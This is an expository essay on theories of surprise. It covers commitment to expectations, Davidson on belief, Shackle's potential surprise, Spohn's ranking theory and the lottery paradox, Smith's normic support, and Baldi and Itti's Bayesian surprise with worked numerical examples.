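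It is hard to say whether a brick coming through the window contradicts an expectation. You may be able to infer easily, from what you know about your street, that nothing will come through the window tonight. In that case you had a passive expectation, and the premise about commitment holds. But if the possibility was too remote for you to have ruled it out even implicitly, the brick is like the building with no façade. Ortony and Partridge hold that in such cases there was no earlier expectation, active or passive, to contradict. They therefore support only half of the usual reply, because they agree that assumptions count as expectations but think that some surprises contradict no expectation of either kind.

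### Does the reply prove too much?

If unspoken assumptions count as expectations, everything may end up counting. Lorini and Castelfranchi (2007), in *The cognitive structure of surprise*, show how this can happen by distinguishing two reactions. In *mismatch-based surprise*, an event contradicts something a person is checking at that moment. A man runs into Florence station at exactly eight to catch the eight o'clock train to Rome, looks for it, and sees that it isn't there. In *astonishment*, the person was not checking for anything like the event but finds it implausible after consulting what they know. Bill is waiting in his office for Mary, who has promised to come at six. At 5:53 he answers a knock and finds a policeman. This does not contradict his expectation, since Mary may still arrive at six, but he would never have expected a policeman.

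The two authors make mismatch-based surprise as strong as the probability the person gave to the expectation that failed, and astonishment as strong as the probability the person would have given to the event *not* happening. The measure of astonishment is flawed because it again equates the surprising with the unlikely. A driver at the mall who stops to work out afterwards how probable it was to see a green X3 with a 5 in its plate gets 1 in 5,800. The probability against it was therefore 0.9998, and by this measure the driver should be almost completely astonished.

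A defender of commitment therefore has to count the brick, but not the BMW, as contradicting an assumption, and can't use probability to distinguish them. Suppose a house gets a brick through its window on one evening every 10,000 years. The brick then has a Shannon surprise of 21.8 bits, less than the 24.3 bits for a green BMW X3 with the plate 7259.

A better test is whether the event goes against a belief the person held. In *Why do we feel surprise?*, a page from Castelfranchi's institute, ISTC-CNR, a policeman comes to arrest an innocent person, who is astonished because the arrest destroys some deep-rooted beliefs, for instance that honest people do not get arrested. The brick likewise goes against the belief that the street is safe and the evening quiet. The BMW goes against no belief, because you believed only that some car would be in the next space, and one was.

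A low probability is not enough to make an event surprising. Carla finds the same red car next to her parking space on 99 mornings in 100, and a green BMW on the other. Dan parks next to a space that 100 different cars use equally often, including the green BMW. The BMW has a probability of 1%, or 6.6 bits of Shannon information, for both drivers, but only Carla has reason to be surprised by it. One formula that Macedo and colleagues consider captures this difference by subtracting the probability of what happened from the probability of the likeliest alternative. If three candidates in an election have probabilities of 55%, 40% and 5%, the formula gives surprises of 0, 0.15 and 0.50 for their victories. For the BMW, it gives 0.98 for Carla and 0 for Dan.

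Like Weaver's index, though, the formula works only with the right list of alternatives. If Dan's possibilities are "the green BMW" and "any other car", the likeliest alternative has a probability of 99% and he scores 0.98 as well. So the alternatives have to be ones the person had beliefs about, and neither Dan nor anyone else parking a car has beliefs about "any car but a green BMW".

The premise becomes trivial unless there is a way to find out what people believe without waiting to see what surprises them. Otherwise a defender could credit people with an assumption whenever they were surprised, and then explain the surprise by that assumption. Asking "do you expect a brick?" doesn't help, because people will say no, as they would about the BMW. An open question works better. Asked what she will find next to her space, Carla will say the red car, while Dan will say that he has no idea.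 The television viewer, asked what will happen in the next few minutes, will say "nothing much", which a brick would contradict. Even North, asked before the deal, would probably have predicted a mixture of suits.

This test is rough. Few people could answer an open question about the number 89, and the answer "nothing much" is vague enough for a defender of the premise to apply it to many events. But the test can still count against the premise, because if people were often surprised by things about which they had no answer to the open question, commitment would not be necessary for surprise.

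Maguire and Maguire would instead say that Dan's picture of the car park is general enough to fit any car. Their account came from experiments in which students gave two prospects of rain the same low probability but rated one as much more surprising. The two descriptions agree on these cases and differ only on timing. A defender of commitment holds that the belief was there before the brick, while Maguire and Maguire hold that people mostly try to fit the event into their picture afterwards. A person may well do both, holding a vague belief beforehand and finding out what it ruled out only when the brick lands.

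### Davidson's coin

In *Rational Animals* (1982), the American philosopher Donald Davidson set a very demanding standard for the kind of mind that can commit to a belief. He gives the example of believing there is a coin in his pocket, emptying the pocket and being surprised to find no coin. He argues that he could have been startled without having any beliefs, but not surprised. So far, this agrees with the premise about commitment.

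Davidson then adds that a change of belief is not enough for surprise. He must also be aware of the contrast between his earlier belief that the coin was there and what he believes now. This awareness is a belief about a belief, the belief that the earlier one was false. Surprise therefore requires the *concept* of belief, the idea of a state that can be true or false. Davidson was inclined to think that every surprise involves judging an earlier belief false, but he did not insist on it.

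The rest of the essay links this concept to language. To understand what other people say, one has to think about the same things as they do and be able to disagree with them, which requires the idea of a world that is as it is whatever anybody thinks. Davidson admits that he doesn't know how to show that language is the *only* way to acquire this idea, but he offers an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because triangulation takes two vantage points. He suggests that language provides the second one. If he is right, dogs and newborn babies cannot be surprised, because they have no language.

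Davidson knew how strange this sounds. He uses an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks up the oak. It seems natural to say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak. But the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and Davidson asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. Nobody can say, and he takes this as a reason to doubt that the dog has any definite belief.

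Donald Weiss also gives the example of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who has no language and whom people watch through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats a piece of metal and finds he cannot hammer it into shape. He paces, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up and builds a much bigger fire, which works. Weiss infers that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agrees that Arthur must have reflected on them if he was surprised, but thinks Weiss's description takes the surprise for granted.

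The weak step is from having a belief overturned to believing that it was false. Reisenzein and colleagues attribute surprise to an evolved mechanism that detects discrepancies between new information and a person's *schemas*, their organised knowledge of what things are usually like. A mechanism can register a mismatch between two things without classing either as false, as a thermostat does with two temperatures. Butterfill, in *awareness of belief*, raises a related doubt. If Tom thinks it isn't raining and knows that Molly thinks it is, Davidson would say that Tom cannot be aware of these beliefs without understanding that a belief may be mistaken. Other philosophers disagree. The philosopher Adina Roskies argues that a thinner concept of belief would be enough for Davidson's account of how we interpret one another.

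Babies and animals do react when things go differently from usual. Infants too young to speak look longer when a toy seems to pass through a solid wall. Monkeys that have watched someone hide a piece of banana will search for it if they find lettuce there instead. Davidson might call these reactions startle, but finding a banana missing is no more sudden or intense than finding a coin missing.

Davidson also argues that creatures can discriminate, learn and generalise without believing anything. Someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile by saying that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and this false explanation would still predict the missile's path. That is a fair warning about felt surprise, because the length of an infant's gaze doesn't reveal what the infant feels. It is a weaker objection to expectation, because the infant and the monkey must have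 kept some record of how things were or usually are, or the change would have made no difference to them. The argument for commitment requires only something for the event to go against, so it doesn't need Davidson's further condition. It does have to allow for expectations that fall short of full beliefs. Baras and Na'aman are inclined to allow these for separate reasons, since they think of a belief as more explicit than an expectation.

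### Agreeing about the cases

Baras and Na'aman reject the premise about commitment, yet they agree with Faraji and colleagues about nearly every case. They give the examples of the exact distance from the reader's face to the page and the exact number of specks of dust on the reader's desk. Whatever the figure turns out to be, the reader did not expect it and will not be surprised by it. Baras and Na'aman call the figure unexpected, because for them an event is unexpected if the person merely failed to expect it. Faraji and colleagues would call it unlikely but not unexpected. Both accounts need something besides low probability to explain why the reader isn't surprised. Faraji and colleagues build it into the meaning of "unexpected", while Baras and Na'aman add a separate requirement that the fact be significant to the person.

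So far the difference has been only verbal, but it matters when someone holds half the tickets in a lottery. Baras and Na'aman think a little surprise is fitting if that person wins, since a great deal of money could just as easily have gone elsewhere. If the premise about commitment is right, no surprise is fitting, because at even odds the person was not committed to losing. Improbability can't account for the feeling either, because the win has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin landing heads. A defender of the premise can reply that the winner feels joy or relief. Baras and Na'aman leave room for this reply, as they leave open the view that surprise is neutral and often accompanies such emotions. Still, it is hard to see how anyone would distinguish the two feelings in a person who has just become rich.

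The philosopher Adam Morton (2014), in *surprise*, offers a harder case for the defender, because it involves no prize. You know that a fair coin will land heads four times in a row about once in sixteen tries. Yet Morton writes that your eyebrows surely rise when it lands heads for the fourth time. You were not committed to tails on that toss, or shouldn't have been. The most promising reply is that you assumed something about the whole run. Fourteen of the sixteen possible runs contain both heads and tails, and many people would probably say "some of each" if asked beforehand what they will get.

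## Belief defined by potential surprise

The English economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that asking people how surprised they would be by an outcome was a better way to find out what they believe than asking what they expect. He set out the idea in *Expectation in Economics* (1949) and laid down its axioms in *Decision, Order and Time* (1961). According to Earl and Littleboy's *Potential Surprise and Choice* (2014), the earlier book made him a star for a time among theorists of choice under uncertainty.

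The *potential surprise* of an outcome is how surprised you judge you would be if it happened while you still saw the world as you do today. It ranges from zero, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to complete astonishment, for one you are sure cannot happen. Because it is a judgement about a feeling rather than the feeling itself, you can assign it to outcomes that never happen. Shackle used potential surprise to define belief, saying that you believe something to the degree that you would be surprised if it proved false.

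### Degrees with no fixed total

Suppose Eva thinks she left her keys on the hall table. Finding them there would not surprise her at all, so that outcome gets 0. Finding them in her coat would surprise her a little (1), finding them at the office rather more (2), and learning that a thief had taken them a good deal more (4). Two of Shackle's rules matter most here:

- In a complete list of possibilities, at least one has degree zero.
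- The degree for "A or B" is the smaller of the degrees for A and for B.

Eva's degree for "the keys are not on the table" is therefore 1, the smallest of 1, 2 and 4. Since that is above zero, she believes they are on the table. An outcome and its opposite cannot both have a positive degree, because together they make a complete list. But both can have degree zero, and then the person has no opinion, like the driver at the mall.

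Potential surprise measures belief through disbelief. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, explains that this is because you can wholeheartedly believe in only one of several rival outcomes but can disbelieve in as many as you like. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so one outcome can gain only what others lose, but degrees of disbelief have no such total.

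Probability and potential surprise work differently when a new possibility comes to mind. Suppose Eva remembers that her cat likes to push things off the table. If she gives "the cat has hidden them" a probability of 4%, she must take those four points from the other possibilities, even though she has learnt nothing about her coat, her office or thieves. On Shackle's scale, she can give the new possibility a degree of 1 without changing the others.

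Shackle cared about this because people who make important decisions never have a complete list of what might happen. In Derbyshire's example, someone who is sure that an urn holds only red and black balls draws a yellow one. She had given yellow a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so she has to start again with a new list. She could have set aside some probability for "something else", but nobody knows how much to set aside, and people tend to set aside too little. For example, they may estimate their chance of being late tomorrow as lower than the sum of the chances they give to oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and meeting a friend on the way. Shackle also used a catch-all of this kind, but the degree of potential surprise assigned to it does not reduce the degrees assigned to the other possibilities.

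This advantage is smaller than it looks. A defender of probability can make room for the cat by reducing all the old probabilities in the same proportion, so that the office remains nine times as probable as the thief. A new possibility can also overturn Eva's beliefs, even if her old disbeliefs survive. If she decides that the cat is a perfectly possible culprit, with zero potential surprise, then the potential surprise of "not on the table" also drops to zero, and she no longer believes that the keys are on the table.

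### Ranks of disbelief

Shackle's original rule gave "A and B" the larger of A's and B's degrees of potential surprise. But heads and tails each have degree zero on a coin toss, so the rule also gave degree zero to getting both on one toss, which is impossible. Shackle accepted criticism of the rule and revised it to include the degree that B would have if A happened, but did not explain where this conditional degree came from.

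The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn supplied the missing part in *ranking theory*, which Spohn first presented in 1983 and developed most fully in *The Laws of Belief* (2012). Spohn (2009), in *A Survey of Ranking Theory*, gives each proposition A a rank of disbelief κ(A), which is zero, a positive number or infinity. A proposition that is bound to be true has rank 0, and a contradiction has rank ∞. The remaining rules are

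κ(A or B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

κ(B given A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A).

A person believes A when κ(not A) is above zero. A rank of zero for A itself is not enough, since it means only that the person doesn't disbelieve A.

Eva uses the conditional rule to revise her beliefs as she searches. When she finds that the keys are not on the table, she subtracts the rank of that discovery, 1, from the rank of each remaining possibility. The comparison table lists her ranks beside invented probabilities for the same search.

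| Where the keys are | At first | Not on the table | Not in the coat either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall table | rank 0 (94%) | | |
| Coat | rank 1 (5%) | rank 0 (83%) | |
| Office | rank 2 (0.9%) | rank 1 (15%) | rank 0 (90%) |
| Stolen | rank 4 (0.1%) | rank 3 (1.7%) | rank 2 (10%) |

At each stage Eva has a definite belief about where her keys are, first on the table, then in her coat, then in the office. The probabilities move in the same direction, but they don't determine whether 83% is enough for her to believe that the keys are in her coat.

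The two columns of numbers resemble each other because ranks, like bits, add up along a chain of events. Not finding the keys on the table has rank 1, and then finding them at the office adds another 1, for the office's original total of 2. In Shannon surprise, the same two steps score 4.1 and 2.7 bits, for the office's original 6.8. For alternatives, however, we add probabilities but take the minimum of the ranks. Spohn explains this by comparing ranks to logarithms of probability in which each whole rank is infinitely less probable than the one below it. Adding an infinitely smaller probability makes a negligible difference, so only the most likely alternative matters.

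Evidence can be less firm than the sight of an empty table. Spohn's example is learning that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle from a sensational newspaper, from a famous zoologist's article in *Nature*, or by going there and seeing them. We should believe the same proposition with different firmness in each case. Suppose that before Eva looks anywhere, a flatmate says the keys are probably in her coat, and Eva accepts this with firmness 1. The coat drops to rank 0 and every other possibility rises by 1, so the table now has rank 1, the office 3 and the thief 5. Eva now believes the keys are in the coat, but finding them on the table would surprise her only a little.

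### A million tickets

In a fair lottery with a million tickets and exactly one winner, a win for any given ticket has a probability of one in a million and a Shannon surprise of 19.9 bits. Some ticket must win, so at least one possible winner has rank zero. If you have no reason to treat the tickets differently, they all have rank zero. If they all had rank 1 instead, then by the minimum rule "some ticket wins" would also have rank 1, and you would disbelieve something you know to be true.

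| Proposition | Probability | Rank | Do you believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 wins | 0.0001% | 0 | No |
| Ticket 1 loses | 99.9999% | 0 | No |
| One of the first 500,000 tickets wins | 50% | 0 | No |
| Some ticket wins | 100% | 0 | Yes |

So a win can be as improbable as you like and still have no potential surprise. The green BMW that Dan finds next to his parking space also has zero potential surprise, because he has no reason to rule out any of the 100 cars that park there. Regrouping the cars doesn't change this. If Dan's list contains only "the green BMW" and "any other car", both still have rank zero, whereas Weaver's index and the formula of Macedo and colleagues change with the list. An ordinary bridge hand also gets zero, no matter how precisely the player describes it.

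Ranks also distinguish Anna, who disbelieves that her coin is biased, from Ben, who gives all three kinds of coin rank zero. But heads has rank zero for both. And if all bridge hands have rank zero, thirteen spades does too. The rules allow a player to give that hand a higher rank but provide no reason to do so.

Many people will find it odd to say that you don't believe your ticket will lose. The alternative is to count a high enough probability, say 99%, as belief. Beliefs then clash as expectations did, because you believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win. The American philosopher Henry Kyburg described this *lottery paradox* in 1961. With a 99% threshold, you also believe that the first 10,000 tickets will all lose, since the chance of that is exactly 99%, but not that the first 10,001 will.

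Kyburg avoided the problem by denying that someone who may believe two things separately may always believe both together. Spohn objects that someone who believes each but not both has not grasped the meaning of "and". Martin Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, finds it hard to accept that someone could be justified in each of a set of beliefs while knowing that they cannot all be true. Defenders of Kyburg can point to a careful author who believes every sentence in a book but is sure that it contains a mistake somewhere. That seems sensible, but ranking theory rules it out.

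Shackle and Spohn keep the rule that if you believe two things separately, you should believe them together, and they deny that high probability is enough for belief. Smith does the same but has to answer an objection from the philosopher Richard Foley, who points out that your evidence that a lottery ticket will lose seems as strong as your evidence that the room you just left still has furniture in it. If the odds don't entitle you to believe that the ticket will lose, it is hard to see how you could believe that the furniture is still there, or much else.

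### Improbable but not abnormal

Smith answers that evidence can be strong in two ways. Suppose a computer picks its background colour at random when it starts, with a one in a million chance of red and otherwise blue. The owner turns it on and leaves the room. Bruce, who knows nothing about this, walks in and sees a blue screen. The owner can be 99.9999% sure that the screen is blue. Bruce should be less sure, because people occasionally hallucinate or misjudge colours in odd lighting. Yet Bruce may simply say "it's blue", while the owner ought to say only that it is overwhelmingly likely to be blue.

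If Bruce turns out to be wrong, something must have gone wrong, perhaps a trick of the light or a fault in his eyes. The owner could be wrong without anything having gone wrong, because red was one of the million numbers and needs no more explanation than any of the others. Smith calls a situation *abnormal* when it requires special explanation. Evidence gives *normic support* to a proposition if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the proposition to be false than true. Smith holds that a belief is justified only if it has normic support, however probable it is.

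An event can be normal in this sense without being frequent. Smith gives the example of Tim, who gets home late day after day because of roadworks. We might still say that Tim would normally be home by six, because each late arrival has an explanation and an arrival by six needs none.

A lottery win is improbable but not abnormal, so you are not justified in believing that your ticket will lose. If the furniture has vanished in the last half-minute, there must be an explanation, so you may believe it is still there. Smith treats an example from John Hawthorne similarly. Hawthorne observes that we also rely on the odds when we think a healthy acquaintance won't have a fatal heart attack soon. Smith replies that we don't regard health as a lottery, and that a sudden death would call for an explanation that continued good health would not.

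Smith's theory has nearly the same structure as Spohn's. Degrees of abnormality can serve as ranks, and if two propositions each have normic support, so does their conjunction. Smith adds an account of where the degrees might come from, on which an outcome deserves disbelief when it would take something out of the ordinary to bring it about.

Smith, in *Between Probability and Certainty*, applies the idea to surprise. A hundred people attend a concert, but the organisers sold only one ticket, so 99 of them are gatecrashers. You know only that Joe was there. Learning that Joe had the ticket might surprise you in one sense, but in another sense it is unsurprising, since somebody had it and Joe was as likely as anyone. If a witness reported seeing Joe climb the fence, Joe's innocence would mean that the witness had lied or made a mistake, and it would surprise you in both senses, even though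 the witness might well be less than 99% reliable.

That division is useful, but it is less clear that it should rest on the need for explanation. Baras and Na'aman hold that some surprising facts need no explanation, and that some unsurprising facts do need one. An unsolved murder in a violent city might be an example of the second kind. Philosophers also disagree about which facts call for explanation. *Calling for Explanation* (2020) describes opposing views on which every fact does or none does, and explores the proposal that only facts of an extraordinary type do. Smith leaves the theory of explanation open, so the division depends a good deal on our ability to recognise abnormal events.

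### Where ranks come from

Spohn admits to choosing the ranks in a worked example arbitrarily, though plausibly, and Eva's numbers are no better founded. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants to explain surprise by belief. On Shackle's definition, an event that would surprise you is one that you disbelieved. The premise that links the unexpected with commitment is then true by definition, and the explanation of surprise is circular.

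Ranking theorists can measure ranks without mentioning surprise, by looking at how people give up beliefs. If Eva learns that she is wrong either about her keys or about the date, without learning which, she will keep the belief she holds more firmly. Kern-Isberner, Skovgaard-Olsen and Spohn, in *Ranking Theory*, report that the way a person gives up beliefs one after another determines all of the person's ranks, except for the choice of unit, provided that the person follows the theory's rules. One could then test whether the ranks predict what surprises the person. Following the rules is a lot to expect of real people, however, and because the unit is arbitrary, Eva's 2 can't be compared with her flatmate's 2.

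The threshold for belief is also a matter of choice. For example, Eva could count as believing something only if the rank of its opposite is above 3, rather than above 0. Unlike a probability threshold, any such threshold keeps her beliefs consistent and lets her believe the conjunction of any claims she believes separately.

### Does winning surprise the winner?

If each ticket has zero potential surprise, winning should not surprise its holder. But a holder who honestly answers Shackle's question, "how surprised would I be if my ticket won?", will probably say "very". By Shackle's test, that person disbelieves that the ticket will win.

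This answer doesn't break the rules, which require only that at least one possible winner have rank zero. You can give your own ticket a rank of 3 and all the others zero. Each of a million ticket holders can do the same for their own ticket without contradicting themselves. But nothing in your evidence sets your ticket apart, so Smith would call the belief unjustified.

Your other beliefs may still commit you to believing that your ticket will lose. Suppose you believe that you won't be able to afford a yacht next year, and that a win would make you rich enough to buy one. By the minimum rule, you must then disbelieve that you will win at least as strongly as you disbelieve that you will be able to afford the yacht. So you have to either believe that your ticket will lose or give up a belief about the yacht that most people with modest incomes take for granted. Where such a belief really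 does depend on ruling out a merely improbable event, Smith would give it up and have you say only that the yacht is very unlikely. But a win would contradict the belief of people who do take it for granted, which would explain their surprise without appealing to the odds. Their surprise may also be partly due to their stake in the result.

### Ranks and betting odds

Ranks are of little help in deciding what a lottery ticket is worth. Suppose two fair lotteries each have a $1,000 prize, but one has 100 tickets and the other has a million. A win has rank zero in both, but a ticket is worth $10 on average in the first and a tenth of a cent in the second. Shackle's theory of choice has the same limitation. It holds that people weigh only the most striking good outcome and the most striking bad one. How striking an outcome is depends on its payoff and its potential surprise, which are the same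 in both lotteries.

Spohn points out that if believing something meant giving it a probability of 100%, you would have to be ready to bet your life on it, and people would do that for very few of their beliefs. Researchers have built theories of decision for ranks, but Spohn prefers, at least as a matter of method, to study belief and probability separately, as two theories with parallel rules.

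One of Smith's examples seems to show that belief can guide action where odds do not. Bob has a ticket in a local lottery with 100 tickets and another in a national lottery with a million. A television announcer reads out a number other than his for the local draw, and he has heard nothing about the national one. It is reasonable for him to throw away the local ticket but not the national one. Yet if announcers get the number wrong once in 1,000 draws, his chance of having won the local lottery is still about one in 100,000, ten times his chance in the national lottery. The size of the prizes may explain what he does with the tickets, since at those odds a local prize of $1,000 is worth a cent and a national prize of $1 million is worth a dollar. It doesn't explain why he can properly say "I lost" about the local lottery but only "I've almost certainly lost" about the national one.

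## Surprise as change of belief

When Eva found the hall table empty, her beliefs about the keys changed a good deal. Some researchers measure her surprise by the size of that change, rather than by how firmly she had disbelieved that the table would be empty.

In *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, the computer scientist Pierre Baldi (2002) objected that Shannon's theory leaves out the person who receives the information. The genome of the AIDS virus, a string of about 10,000 letters, matters greatly to a virologist but interests few other people. Baldi proposed measuring how much the data change an observer's belief distribution. The observer starts with a *prior*, a set of weights on rival models, which Bayes' rule updates to a *posterior* after the observation. *Bayesian surprise* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two.

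An observation that changes none of your beliefs has no Bayesian surprise, however improbable it is. The green BMW at the mall has none, because you believed that all sorts of cars come and go there, and you still do. Finding it in the red car's place at work can change your beliefs. Suppose you are 99% sure that the red car's owner parks there as usual, in which case you would find a different car on one morning in 200. You give the remaining 1% to the possibility that the owner has left or moved, in which case you would find a different car half the time. Finding the BMW then raises that 1% to 50%. The Bayesian surprise is 2.3 bits if the later belief comes first in the divergence, and 0.9 bits if the earlier one does.

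### Which belief comes first

Baldi put the earlier belief first. With π(θ) for the prior weight of a model and π(θ|x) for its weight after the observation x, the formula is

S = Σ π(θ) · log₂ [π(θ) / π(θ|x)].

Three years later Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, turned it round:

S = Σ π(θ|x) · log₂ [π(θ|x) / π(θ)].

They also gave surprise a unit, the "wow". A model whose weight doubles contributes one wow, and the total surprise is the average over all the models, weighted by the posterior. Since the logarithm is to base 2, a wow equals one bit. Modirshanechi and colleagues went back to the 2002 order.

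Baldi thought the lack of symmetry would seldom matter, and it makes little difference for Anna and Ben. When the coin lands heads, Ben's Bayesian surprise is 0.14 bits with the earlier belief first and 0.13 bits with the later one first. Anna's is 0.02 bits either way.

The order matters a great deal when an observation rules something out. Eva thought there was a 94% probability that the keys were on the table. If she finds the table empty, that probability drops to zero, and Baldi's formula divides by it and returns infinity. Worse, the formula also returns infinity if she finds the keys on the table, where she expected them, because that rules out the coat, the office and the thief. In Itti and Baldi's order, the empty table scores 4.1 bits and the keys on the table 0.09, which is far more sensible.

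A defender of the 2002 order can answer that anyone can misread a scene. If Eva allows a one-in-a-million chance that she has done so, no weight reaches zero, and the scores become 14.7 bits for the empty table and 1.1 bits for the keys. The ranking is now right, but the scores depend heavily on how much Eva trusts her eyesight.

One way to avoid the choice is to subtract the entropy of the later belief from that of the earlier one, but Baldi rejected this because the result can be negative. For example, the empty table makes Eva less certain, raising the entropy of her belief from 0.37 to 0.73 bits, so the difference is negative even though she has learnt something.

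### A coin that could have any bias

Anna and Ben considered only three kinds of coin. Suppose instead that Fay knows nothing about her coin and spreads her belief evenly over every bias from 0 (never heads) to 1 (always heads). Her averaged probability of heads is one half, so either result of the first toss has a Shannon surprise of 1 bit. After one head, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each bias θ by θ and rescales, which gives a posterior density of 2θ. With the earlier belief first, the Bayesian surprise is

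∫₀¹ log₂ [1 / (2θ)] dθ = 1/ln 2 − 1 = 0.44 bits.

As Fay keeps tossing the coin, each toss shifts her predicted probability of heads, but it returns to one half whenever she has seen equal numbers of heads and tails. The later such a tie comes, the less she learns from the next toss.

| Tosses so far | Shannon surprise of the next head | Bayesian surprise, earlier belief first | Bayesian surprise, later belief first |
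|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 bit | 0.44 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 5 heads, 5 tails | 1 bit | 0.063 bits | 0.058 bits |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 1 bit | 0.0071 bits | 0.0070 bits |
| 500 heads, 500 tails | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits | 0.0007 bits |

Baldi proved that, at least for coins and for measurements with a bell-shaped spread, the Bayesian surprise of the next observation shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observations so far. For Fay's balanced coin it is about 0.72/N bits. The values given by the two orders also converge, which supports Baldi's view that the choice between them matters little, at least where beliefs change only slightly.

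The table fits experience well in one respect. By the thousandth toss, nobody watching a fair coin is surprised by the result, yet the Shannon surprise of each toss is still 1 bit.

### Why television static is boring

Baldi's favourite example was television static, or "white snow". If each pixel on a 640 by 480 screen is black or white at random, any particular frame has a probability of 1 in 2³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ and therefore a Shannon surprise of 307,200 bits. By Shannon's measure, static is the most informative thing on television, although it is dull to watch.

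Now suppose the static interrupts a film, and you had given an interruption at that moment a probability of one in a thousand. The first frame of static makes you practically certain that the film has gone. Its Bayesian surprise, the KL divergence of your new belief from your old one, is about 10 bits. The second frame fits what you already believe, so its Bayesian surprise is practically zero.

| | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
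|---|---|---|
| First frame of static | 307,210 bits | 10 bits |
| Second frame of static | 307,200 bits | 0 bits |

The surprise when static begins also appears in the Shannon figures, as the extra 10 bits, but the information in the pixels is much larger. Bayesian surprise leaves out the pixel detail because none of your beliefs depend on which pixels are white. Baldi notes that the onset of static deserves attention because it may mean a storm, an earthquake, a toddler playing with the controls or a military coup. Bayesian surprise also explains why an ordinary bridge hand is unsurprising, as long as the player never doubts that the deal was fair.

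Baldi treats relevance, surprise and Shannon information as three separate things. If you are searching the web for a car and come upon a picture of Marilyn Monroe, the picture may be highly surprising and quite irrelevant. Bayesian surprise counts any change of belief, including changes about matters you don't care about. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* repeats the static example and describes Bayesian surprise as predictability weighted by usefulness or relevance, which goes further than Baldi's account.

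### How far the models disagree

The link between the two measures is exact. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that, in a world whose rules don't change, with the earlier belief first,

Bayesian surprise = Σ π(θ) · [−log₂ p(x|θ)] − [−log₂ P(x)].

The first term is the average Shannon surprise the event would have if one were sure of each model in turn. The second is the event's actual Shannon surprise, which uses the averaged probability P(x). Baldi had already derived the same equation in 2002.

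For Ben's coin, heads has a Shannon surprise of 2 bits under the model in which it comes up 25% of the time, 1 bit under the fair one and 0.42 bits under the one in which it comes up 75% of the time. Ben's average is 1.14 bits. Subtracting the actual surprise of 1 bit leaves the 0.14 bits found above. Anna gives most of her weight to the fair coin, so her average is 1.02 bits.

The difference measures how much the observer's models disagree about the event. If they all gave it the same probability, the two terms are equal and the Bayesian surprise is zero, even if that probability was one in a million. Itti and Baldi use this to criticise systems that look for outliers. Data that are extremely improbable under one hypothesis, and just as improbable under its only rival, are outliers but give no reason to prefer either hypothesis.

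The task in *Neural signals encoding shifts in beliefs* separates the two quantities. On each trial, participants saw a shape and heard a tone, then won or lost a few pence. Either the shapes or the tones predicted the outcome with 90% reliability, and participants had to work out which. The rule occasionally switched without warning. Suppose a participant is 80% sure that the shapes predict the outcome.

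| Cues | Outcome | Shannon surprise | Bayesian surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and tone both predict a win | Loss | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |
| Shape predicts a win, tone predicts a loss | Loss | 1.9 bits | 0.74 bits |

A loss after two good cues is less probable than a loss after conflicting cues, but it counts equally against shapes and tones, so the participant's opinion stays at 80%. A loss after conflicting cues lowers it to 31%. If a brain signal is large on one kind of trial and small on the other, an experimenter can therefore tell whether it follows the improbability of the loss or the change in belief.

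### Where people look

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eye movements. They showed eight people clips from a collection of 50, more than 25 minutes of video: crowded streets by day and night, video games, news, sport and commercials. Four people watched each clip while a camera tracked their right eyes. This gave 10,192 *saccades*, the quick jumps the eye makes from one place to another.

A computer program divided the picture in the same clips into small patches and ran each patch through 72 detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion. It then calculated how far each new stretch of video shifted a simple set of beliefs about what that patch was like, producing a map of Bayesian surprise that changed from moment to moment. For every saccade, the researchers compared the map's value where the eye was about to land with its value at a place chosen at random.

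Over 72% of the saccades went to places more surprising than the average. The share rose to 76% when at least two people looked at the same place at once, 80% when at least three did and 84% when all four did. Surprise was concentrated in a few parts of the picture, so most places were probably less surprising than the average, and a viewer looking around at random would have landed on a more surprising place less than 50% of the time.

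The researchers ran five other maps through the same test. Three responded to fixed properties of the image, namely variation in brightness, the density of edges, and the entropy of each patch. The other two responded to motion and *saliency*, meaning places that differ sharply from their surroundings. The surprise map was best at separating human choices from random ones, scoring nearly 20% higher than saliency and 60% higher than entropy. It may do better than saliency because something can stand out without remaining surprising, as when a steadily blinking light keeps differing from its still background but is surprising only for a moment.

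Baldi and Itti (2010), in *Of bits and wows*, report that surprise predicted where a person looked better than every other measure tested except the gazes of the other three viewers. Surprise scored 0.7 and the other viewers' gazes scored 0.8, on a scale where chance scores 0.5 and simple contrast in brightness scored about 0.6.

These are good results for a program given no information about what it was shown, but they concern attention, and nobody asked the viewers whether anything had surprised them. The beliefs belonged to simulated detectors, and the researchers say that their measure left out the viewers' own higher-level beliefs. Attracting a glance is also different from holding attention. The monkeys in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* tended to look away from both very predictable and very unexpected events, a pattern that earlier studies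 had found in people. That study scored events by Shannon surprise, so it does not contradict Itti and Baldi, but it suggests that more surprise need not mean more attention.

### Does it come too late?

Faraji and colleagues object that Bayesian surprise can be evaluated only after learning, because it compares the old belief with the new one. The brain reacts sooner than that, since the P300, an electrical response recorded from the scalp and associated with violated expectations, appears within 400 milliseconds of the event. Faraji and colleagues' working hypothesis is that the brain evaluates surprise before it recognises, infers or learns anything, so that surprise can control how much it learns. *Information Theoretic Characterization of Uncertainty Distinguishes Surprise From Accuracy Signals* makes a similar distinction, describing most measures as "stimulus-bound" but Bayesian surprise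 as dependent on evidence of learning after the fact.

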